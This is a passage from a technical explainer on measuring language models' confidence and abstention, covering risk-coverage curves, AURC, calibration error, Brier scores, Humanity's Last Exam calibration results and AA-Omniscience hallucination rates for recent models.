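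AUGRC still deliberately combines accuracy and ranking, because a system can avoid giving wrong answers by improving either. AUROC measures the ranking alone.

AURC's heavy penalty for confident errors is partly justified. If a clinic acts only on a system's most confident answers, an error among those is worse than one further down the list. But the clinic would do better to look at the risk at the coverage it plans to use than at an average over all coverages. And on a test with some faulty questions, such as SimpleQA, giving so much weight to one confident answer marked wrong is risky.

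Neither area reflects how much harm an error does, unless the tester includes that in the loss. *UtilityBench* shows that two systems with errors in the same positions have the same AURC, even if one is confidently wrong about drug doses and the other about film titles.

### A model that abstains by itself gives one point

All of this assumes that the system answers every question and the tester decides afterwards which answers to keep. If a model responds "I don't know" to some questions, that selection has already happened, so a normal test gives one coverage value and one risk value, which make a single point rather than a curve.

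Kalai and colleagues report two SimpleQA runs of GPT-5-mini, one with a prompt to guess and one without. Each run gives one point on a risk-coverage plot. The last two rows of this table show what the guessing run's results would have been with enough answers withheld to match the other run's coverage, either at random or with wrong answers withheld first.

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Selective risk |
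|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to guess | 98.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| No instruction | 36.8% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 56.5% |
| Random abstention | 36.8% | 8.1% | 28.7% | 77.9% |
| Perfect abstention | 36.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 40.8% |

GPT-5-mini's abstentions were clearly selective. It kept about twice as many correct answers as it would have by abstaining at random, and its selective risk fell a little over half as much as it would have with perfect abstention. The comparison is approximate because the two runs were separate, so some of its answers may also have changed.

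These two points don't show what GPT-5-mini's error rate would be at, say, 60% coverage. Adding confidence scores to the answers from the uninstructed run would extend the curve to the left of 36.8%, but not to the right, because the model didn't answer the other questions. Telling the model to guess supplies nearly all of the missing answers, though the instruction might also change how it answers. If a tester leaves out the declined questions and draws a "full" curve from the rest, the point marked 100% coverage is actually at 36.8% of all the questions.

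### Comparing models at matched coverage

Comparing two models at different coverages can mislead. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gets more of all the questions right, but neither fact shows which is better at deciding when to abstain. The second model might also get 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

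A tester can compare two models by measuring their risks at the same coverage. If one model abstains by itself, the tester notes its coverage, then sets the other model's confidence threshold so that both answer the same share of questions. Zhang and colleagues used this method to compare a small Qwen model they had trained to abstain with the original model. On TriviaQA, the trained model answered 72.7% of questions and got 16.2% of those answers wrong. At the same coverage, with semantic entropy as its confidence score, the original got 22.1% wrong.

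Even that doesn't prove that the trained model was better at choosing when to abstain, since it may simply have known more answers. To find out, Zhang and colleagues compare the two versions question by question. They count how many of the original's errors the new version corrects, minus how many of its correct answers it spoils, and separately work out what share of the withheld questions the original would have got wrong. (What this revealed about training belongs to a later section.)

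Matching coverage also changes how to read the comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. To match GPT-5-mini's 36.8% coverage, o4-mini would have to withhold about 62% of the answers it normally gives. Its risk would still be 79% if it withheld answers at random, but would fall to 44%, below GPT-5-mini's 57%, if it withheld only wrong ones. o4-mini normally answers 20.6% of all questions correctly, and it would need to keep more than 16.0 of those 20.6 percentage points to have lower risk than GPT-5-mini. We can't tell whether it could without its confidence scores.

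When a prompt told both models to guess, they answered almost every question, and most of the gap in risk disappeared. About 78% of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong, compared with about 80% of o4-mini's.

### Ties and mixed datasets

Models often state their confidence in round numbers, which leaves many answers with the same score. A threshold can't separate tied answers, so their order is arbitrary. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to all ten of its answers and gets six right. If the data file lists the correct answers first, the AURC is 0.113, the same as for a perfect ordering. If the file lists the errors first, the AURC is 0.738. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected risk when tied answers come in random order, which gives 0.4 here and correctly shows that the scores don't distinguish correct answers from errors.

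Hu's models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and for all six general-purpose models these ratings gave a worse AURC than the option probabilities. The coarse scale may be part of the reason. A tester who has only stated confidence can also avoid the problem by plotting only the coverages that a threshold can produce, even if that leaves just four or five points.

Pooling different datasets can make confidence scores look better than they are. Suppose a model gets 95% right on an easy test and 55% right on a hard test of the same length. It gives a score of 0.9 to every answer on the easy test and 0.6 to every answer on the hard one. On the pooled questions, its risk falls from 25% at full coverage to 5% at half coverage, but only because the threshold drops the hard test. Within each test, every answer has the same score, so the scores can't be used to separate right answers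 from wrong ones.

*Safety-Flag* combines seven datasets. To see whether pooling them affected the results, Hu also kept the most confident half of each dataset separately and averaged the risks. The difference was small for most models. At 50% coverage, Gemma-2-9B's risk was 0.084 when pooled and 0.074 when averaged across datasets, and Mistral-7B's was 0.120 and 0.122.

The exception was OLMo-2-7B, whose scores looked worse when pooled, with a risk of 0.247 compared with 0.193 within datasets. The likely reason is that its confidence was far too high on one dataset, BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful content. Its wrong answers there would have ranked above better answers from other datasets in the pooled ranking. The pooled figure is more realistic for a moderation service that uses one threshold for all these kinds of content, while the within-dataset figure better measures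 how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones on a given kind.

### How much a small test can show

A's risk of 0 at 50% coverage is based on only five answers, too few to show that the true risk is low. If the true risk were $b$, the chance of getting all five right would be $(1-b)^5$. This is still 5% when $b$ is 45%, so we can say with 95% confidence only that the true risk is below about 45%. It would take 59 answers without an error to show that the risk is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

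The left end of every curve has this problem, however long the test, because the first few points are calculated from only one, two or three answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, cites AURC's instability at low coverage as a reason to report AUGRC instead. A small sample can also make AURC consistently too high or too low. This is one reason *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which has only 917 images, reports AURC for each split of the data as well as for all splits together.

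One remedy is to draw new samples from the test's own questions many times, recalculate AURC for each and report the range. Hu did this 2,000 times. The 95% range was 0.068 to 0.097 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.079 to 0.116 for Qwen2.5-7B. These ranges overlap, so Gemma's lead on AURC isn't secure even with about 1,400 questions. Comparing the two models on the same resampled questions could give a clearer answer, though.

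### Guaranteeing a level of risk

A tester who picks the threshold that just meets a 5% risk target will often exceed it in use, because the choice partly reflects luck in the test. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* presents a method that accounts for this luck. The user chooses a target risk and an acceptable chance, $\delta$, of exceeding it, and provides a set of graded answers with confidence scores. The method sorts the answers by confidence and searches for a threshold that accepts as many as possible while keeping the risk within the target.

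At each threshold it tries, it counts the $m$ answers that get through and the $w$ errors among them. Instead of comparing $w/m$ with the target, it calculates the highest true risk that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors. This is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{w}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta'$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $w$ errors or fewer if the true risk were $b$. With no errors, it reduces to $(1-b)^m$, as in the example of five correct answers. If $b$ is below the target, the method lowers the threshold to let in more answers; otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each attempt is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck, so the method divides the allowed chance of failure, $\delta$, by the number of thresholds it tries to get $\delta'$. It halves the range of thresholds each time, so it needs only 13 attempts for 5,000 answers.

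Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of images. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with $\delta$ at 0.001. For a target risk of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The measured risk stayed within the guaranteed level at all six targets they report.

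The guarantee limits risk but doesn't ensure any level of coverage. If the scores rank answers badly, the method may find only a threshold that accepts very few answers, or no threshold that meets the target. For example, no threshold would keep B's error rate on accepted answers below a quarter, even on the ten test questions.

It also assumes that the test questions and the questions in use are independent draws from the same source, which is a demanding condition for a chatbot. A threshold that keeps errors below 5% on SimpleQA does not guarantee the same error rate on customers' questions about their phone bills, which differ in subject, wording and difficulty. Changing the model, the prompt or the way of calculating confidence scores would also invalidate the guarantee.

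Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the average over all the answers given. Suppose a tenth of those answers are about medicine, and 32% of the medical answers and 2% of the others are wrong. The overall risk is then 5%. A clinic would need to set a separate threshold, using enough graded answers to medical questions to support it.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same method to a system that identifies molecules from laboratory measurements, and checks the promised risk on data not used to set the threshold. Chatbot developers could run the same check, but to detect a difference between testing and actual use, they would need to grade answers to a fresh sample of users' questions.

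## Measuring whether stated confidence is right

A risk-coverage curve uses only the order of the confidence scores, but applying an answer threshold requires the scores themselves to be right. If the threshold is 75%, a model that assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right half the time will give those answers when it should abstain. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers.

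### From rain forecasts to a reliability diagram

The standard example is a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain each day. Kalai and colleagues use a strict definition of calibration from the statistician A. P. Dawid, which requires that, for every probability the forecaster gives, it rains on about that share of the days with that forecast. Of 100 days with a 70% forecast, about 70 should be wet. A much weaker test requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days, so a forecaster could pass by picking numbers at random around the right average. Neither test works on a single forecast, because a dry day after a 70% forecast is not unusual.

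A language model's stated confidence can be checked in the same way as a forecast of rain, with a correct answer in place of a rainy day. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. The tester groups the answers into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. In this example, all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, to keep the arithmetic simple.

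| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 20–40% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 30% | 0 |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 8 | 40% | 10 |
| 60–80% | 20 | 70% | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| 80–100% | 40 | 95% | 28 | 70% | 25 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence, with one point per bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. This model's two lowest-confidence points lie on the diagonal, and the other three fall further below it as confidence rises, so the model is most overconfident in the highest-confidence bin.

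Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|=0.2\times 10+0.2\times 20+0.4\times 25=16\text{ points}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. The calculation has to average within each bin before comparing confidence with accuracy, because any single answer is either right or wrong. A confidence of 60% is therefore always 40 or 60 points away from the outcome of a single answer, even when calibration is perfect.

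Many papers instead report the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. It is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count more. For this model it is 18.7 points, and it is never lower than the ECE for the same bins.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, another tool from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

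$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. An answer with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The model in the table scores 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. That makes its confidence look almost worthless, but splitting the score into three parts gives a different picture:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b-\text{acc})^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{base difficulty}}$$

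The calibration part is the RMS calibration error squared. The discrimination part grows as the bins' success rates spread out around the model's overall accuracy, acc, and it lowers the score. Base difficulty depends only on accuracy and is highest at 50%, so no change to the confidence scores can reduce it. For this model the sum is 0.035 − 0.038 + 0.25 = 0.247. Its confidence did carry information, since its success rate rose from 10% in the lowest bin to 70% in the highest, but overconfidence cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Without the overconfidence it would have scored 0.212. (The split is exact only if the answers in each bin have the same confidence.)

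Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on how difficult each test is. A model that gets 3% of a test right could score 0.029, which looks excellent, by stating 3% confidence on every answer.

The squaring is there for a reason. Say that a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of $p$, its expected Brier score is

$$0.7(1-p)^2+0.3p^2=(p-0.7)^2+0.21$$

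which is lowest at $p=0.7$. The same algebra works for any other probability, so the honest number always gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Using the plain distance between $p$ and the outcome, without squaring, would not be proper. An honest 70% would then have an expected penalty of 0.42, while claiming 100% would bring it down to 0.30. VB, the photograph test described earlier, has the same fault in the way it rewards stated confidence.

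The logarithmic score is another proper rule. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a prediction that is certain and wrong receives an infinite penalty. Pretraining minimises a loss of this kind, called cross-entropy, which is why it pushes models towards calibration, as Kalai and colleagues describe. Merely reporting a proper score after a test does not have this effect.

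### Good calibration with useless scores, and the reverse

Two hypothetical systems each get 60 of 100 questions right. The constant system's stated confidence is 60% for every answer. The inflated system's stated confidence is 99% for 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 90% for the other 50, of which 12 are right.

| Measure | Constant | Inflated | Inflated, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
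| ECE | 0 | 0.345 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.110 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Error rate at 50% coverage | 40% (expected) | 4% | 4% |

The constant system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish its 40 errors from its correct answers. The inflated system does badly on both ECE and the Brier score but has a good risk-coverage curve. A user who keeps only the half of its answers with the highest confidence gets 48 right out of 50.

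Rescaling fixes the inflated system. A tester who has seen these results can replace 99% with 96% and 90% with 24%, much as changing the temperature corrected the early Anthropic models' scores. In practice, the tester should work out the correction on one set of graded answers and check it on another. Rescaling can't help the constant system, because any rule that turns 60% into another number gives all 100 answers the same new number.

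*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a constant confidence to show that uninformative scores can have a calibration error of exactly zero. It adds that calibration is a property of the confidence scores and the questions together. If the constant system gets 30% right on a harder test, its calibration error rises from 0 to 30 points, although the system hasn't changed.

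Subramani and colleagues compare four sets of scores for a model that gets half its answers right. The ECE and Brier figures for each follow from the definitions:

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% if the answer is right, 0% if wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 75% if right, 25% if wrong | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 50% always | 0 | 0.25 |
| A random number from 25% to 75% | about 0.13 | about 0.27 |

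Confidence scores of 75% for every right answer and 25% for every wrong one separate the two perfectly, but expected calibration error (ECE) ranks them last, below random numbers. The Brier score gives the correct order.

Subramani and colleagues' own measure, Euro, scores the decisions a user makes based on the model's confidence. The user accepts answers with confidence above a threshold $t$. Each correct answer accepted adds $1-t$ to the total and each wrong answer withheld adds $t$. The total is then divided by the total for perfect confidence scores. A user who needs 90% confidence never accepts anything from the model whose confidence is either 75% or 25%, and Euro falls to 0.9. For a user with a threshold of 50%, the same model gets a perfect Euro of 1, although its ECE is 0.25 in both cases.

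If accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of $t$ and withholding a correct one carries a penalty of $1-t$, the Brier score is exactly twice the average penalty when every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It therefore suits a tester who doesn't know how much errors will matter. A clinic that has settled on a 90% threshold should measure the average penalty at that threshold.

Results for recent models also show that the most accurate model doesn't always have the best Brier score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the models, 0.103. A human tester got only 70.5% right and still scored 0.105. At that accuracy, base difficulty alone is 0.208, so the tester must have had a good sense of which answers were doubtful. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the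 score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. Some of the miscalibration was underconfidence. On questions designed to be unknowable, models tended to state 25% but were right far more often.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the test of 2,500 expert-level questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, describes the procedure. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence. The team then calculates the RMS calibration error.

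Most of the models in that paper had errors above 70 points. The table gives five of its results, followed by three from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. The last column adds each model's accuracy and RMS error to give the highest average confidence it could have stated, since average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the RMS error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
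|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |

By late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was about as accurate as the runner-up, but its calibration error was more than twice as large. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy, however, and lists no calibration error for the newly added Sonnet 5.5.

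The drop from the 80s to the leader's 39 doesn't necessarily mean that the leader's confidence is a better guide to whether it is right, because higher accuracy alone could produce the same drop. A model that always states 94% confidence has an error of 91 points when it gets 3% of questions right and 39 points when it gets 55% right. The runner-up is more convincing evidence of improvement, because its average confidence can't have been above about 67%. So is o3, an older model that was much less accurate but seems to have expressed uncertainty more often.

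The team's choice of questions also pushes the error up. A question generally went forward only if several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, failed it. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. On a test of only those 200, it would have 0% accuracy at 80% confidence, an error of 80 points. Some of the early models' apparent overconfidence must come from this selection, though probably not all, since DeepSeek R1 wasn't used for screening and its error was still 73.

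Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because confident correct answers get marked as confident errors. HLE's organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items and retested several models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. In all four cases, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 93 and 97, as one would expect if the model stated roughly 95% confidence throughout and only the marking changed.

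### Why calibration error is not a hallucination rate

The table caption in the preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), described low accuracy combined with high calibration error as "indicative of hallucination". The caption in the 2026 journal version leaves those words out, but Scale Labs' page still treats the early results as strong evidence of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error measures something else. Their counterexamples are the two models from the first section that state 0% confidence every time:

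| Model | Answers that are wrong | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, always states 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always right, always states 0% | 0% | 100 points | 1 |

Switching to the Brier score doesn't help, as the last column shows. Kalai and colleagues accept that confidence stated after the fact can be useful. But they point out that in many applications it would be better to withhold a worthless answer than to show it with a warning, particularly to people who ignore warnings.

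Real models aren't this extreme, and the organisers' reading of the early HLE results was reasonable. GPT-4o could hardly have had an error of 89 points at 2.7% accuracy without giving many wrong answers at high confidence. That reading becomes less safe as accuracy rises, because ECE and the RMS version both ignore whether confidence is above or below accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time with a stated confidence of 50% has the same 40-point error as one that is right 50% of the time with a stated confidence of 90%, but only the second makes confident errors.

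HLE's marking instructions require o3-mini to record 100% confidence when a response states none, so a bare "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. This could make a cautious model look badly calibrated. If a model refused 9% of the questions, as Claude Fable 5 reportedly did, and stated no confidence when refusing, its RMS error could reach 30 points (the square root of 0.09) even if it was perfectly calibrated on everything else.

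One direct measure of confident errors is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confidence above, say, 80%. For the model with 100 answers at the start of this section, that share is 12%.

### How bins and sample size move the result

Two testers can get different expected calibration errors (ECEs) from the same answers if they group them into different confidence bins. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to 50 answers and gets 45 right, and assigns 90% to another 50 and gets 35 right. With a separate bin for each group, both gaps are 20 points, so the ECE is 20 points. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average confidence and the share correct are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. Merging bins can lower the ECE by canceling errors that run in opposite directions, but it can never raise it.

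Papers that report RMS calibration error use different bins. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence and splits them into groups of 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which compares a model's confidence in its own mathematical proofs with whether they pass verification, uses HLE's formula with a group size of 40, on 398 problems. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses 20 bins of equal width. The figures from these papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

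Very small bins cause the opposite problem to very wide ones, because luck alone produces gaps. Ten answers with a confidence of 70% will often include six or eight correct ones, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each bin holds $m$ answers, its measured RMS error will be around

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{6m}}$$

That is about 13 points for bins of 10 answers and 6.5 points for bins of 40. A longer test reduces this noise if the number of bins is fixed. Twenty evenly filled bins give about 9 points on a test of 398 questions and under 4 points on one of 2,500. If the bin size is fixed instead, a longer test just adds more bins and the noise stays the same. The finding that the early models on HLE were badly calibrated still holds, but the difference between scores of 6 and 8 points may be only noise.

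Ties can distort equal-sized groups just as they distort AURC. The constant system should have an error of zero. But if its correct answers come first in the sorted list, groups of 10 will be entirely right or entirely wrong, and the RMS error will be 49 points. Keeping tied answers in the same group avoids this.

Subramani and colleagues compared confidence scores using smooth ECE, which replaces the bins in ECE with a smoothed curve of accuracy against confidence and sets the amount of smoothing from the data. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but a model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence still gets a perfect result. The Brier score avoids both problems, but it also depends on how difficult the questions are.

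A tester who still uses expected calibration error (ECE) can measure how much of it is noise by simulating a perfectly calibrated model. The simulation treats each stated confidence as the true probability that the answer is correct, uses that probability to randomly mark the answer correct or wrong, and calculates the ECE of the results. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test with the same bins. If the real ECE falls within that range, the test is too small to show that the model is miscalibrated.

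## What penalised tests show about current models

A test that penalises wrong answers avoids most of the problems of relying on a model's stated confidence, because the tester only has to count correct answers, wrong answers and questions the model declines. AA-Omniscience, a test of this kind from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has a year of results for leading models. The best models now make far fewer confident errors on it than the best models of late 2025 did, but its hallucination rate is easy to misread.

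### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without web search. One question requires the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8.

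An automated agent using GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, then filtered and revised them, so people only had to review the results. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page and not of Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough, so, as with SimpleQA, the scores don't measure how often a model gets everyday questions wrong.

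The prompt tells the model to give only the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. This makes the rubric partly open, because the prompt says that errors are worse than abstentions but not by how much. It also makes the number of wrong answers a fairly clean count of confident errors in the first sense, meaning wrong answers given without hedging.

A second model grades each response. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" is not attempted. A fourth grade, partially correct, covers answers such as "25" that are accurate but lack the required detail.

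Artificial Analysis calculates two main figures from these grades, apart from accuracy. With $c$ correct, $w$ wrong, $p$ partially correct and $a$ declined responses:

$$\text{net score}=100\times\frac{c-w}{c+w+p+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{w}{w+p+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only three scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. They suggest a future version could deduct half a point per error instead of a full point. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of zero.

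In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty questions, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Part of the new version is public too, which raises the risk that developers will train on it, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page compares the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation is 0.991, and scores on the public questions are 0.2 points lower on average. This is good evidence that the public questions are representative, but weaker evidence about future training, because developers had hardly had time to train on the public questions when the comparison was made at launch.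 If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it may have been trained on them.

### A year of net scores

The highest net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year, though the last figure comes from the new version.

| When | Model with the highest net score | Net score | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 31% |
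| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13 | 54% | 41% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 61% | 21% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 44 | – | – |
| November 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% |

All the figures for wrong answers are derived, as are the correct shares for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Where accuracy is available, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score. Where only the net score and the hallucination rate $h$ are available, both written as fractions, the share of correct answers is

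$$\frac{\text{net score}+h}{1+h}$$

Partial answers don't affect either calculation. The early-November results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The step from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most striking. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed their accuracy as 56% and 55%, so judging by accuracy, the newer model was very slightly worse. But its net score was about 20 points higher, because its share of wrong answers had fallen by almost half. (A change of grading model around that time might account for some of the difference.)

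Different models also led on accuracy and net score in April. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20. It must therefore have got about 37% of the questions wrong, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

A model that leads overall can trail in some subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. For someone choosing a model for legal work, the legal results are more relevant than the overall ranking, but the 600 public questions were too few to give reliable results by subject.

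### Two leaders with different habits

In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The figures in this table are derived, except for Fable 5.1's accuracy and the two net scores.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partially correct | 10% | 37% |
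| Selective risk, ignoring partial answers | 24% | 7% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.54 points. This makes the choice less one-sided than the one between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Someone brainstorming who can easily check each answer could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

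Carbon's score at a penalty of 9 is perhaps the best sign of progress. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in February 2026 all scored below zero at that penalty. Carbon's test used different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but it was designed to be hard, and about 93% of the answers Carbon gave were right.

Carbon may withhold more answers than is best for its net score. Under this scoring, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving, and a model whose answers are right 93% of the time has probably withheld some like that. But the prompt gives no threshold, so withholding them would be a sensible way to follow an instruction to avoid wrong answers.

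These results don't show that Carbon is better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be correct. Testing that would require comparing the models at the same coverage, with Fable 5.1 withholding about 27 of the 90 answers it gives per 100 questions.

The eight-point gap in net score is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. With 3,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way for Fable 5.1 and about 2 for Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5, which came second with 48, is too close to Fable 5.1 to rank the two from these figures alone.

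### One model, several hallucination rates

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original questions. The model answered about two-thirds of all the questions correctly, so the hallucination rate does not mean that nearly three-quarters of its answers were false.

The rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Fable 5.1 did not correctly answer 32.8% of the questions, and 72.6% of those responses were wrong answers. It therefore answered 23.8% of all the questions wrongly. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, so 25.5% of its attempts were wrong. The same errors can be correctly reported as 24% of all questions, 26% of attempts or 73% of responses that were not correct.

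A comparison with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Jackson and colleagues tested at launch, shows how much the denominator matters:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 67% | 16% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong, out of right and wrong answers | 26% | 58% |
| Wrong, out of responses that weren't correct (AA's rate) | 73% | 26% |

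The two models gave almost the same number of wrong answers. Haiku's hallucination rate looks far better because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Fable 5.1 had far fewer of those questions and tried most of them anyway. Yet a user who received an answer from Haiku was more likely than not to get a false one. (The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, which hardly changes the comparison.)

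The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 20 wrong but declines only 5, so its rate rises to 80%. Something similar happened on a smaller scale between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%.

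This confusion also appears in published reports. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those figures can't both be correct under that definition, because they add up to 142%. Applying the 88% to the 46% of responses that weren't correct gives about 40% wrong, which fits the model's net score of 13.

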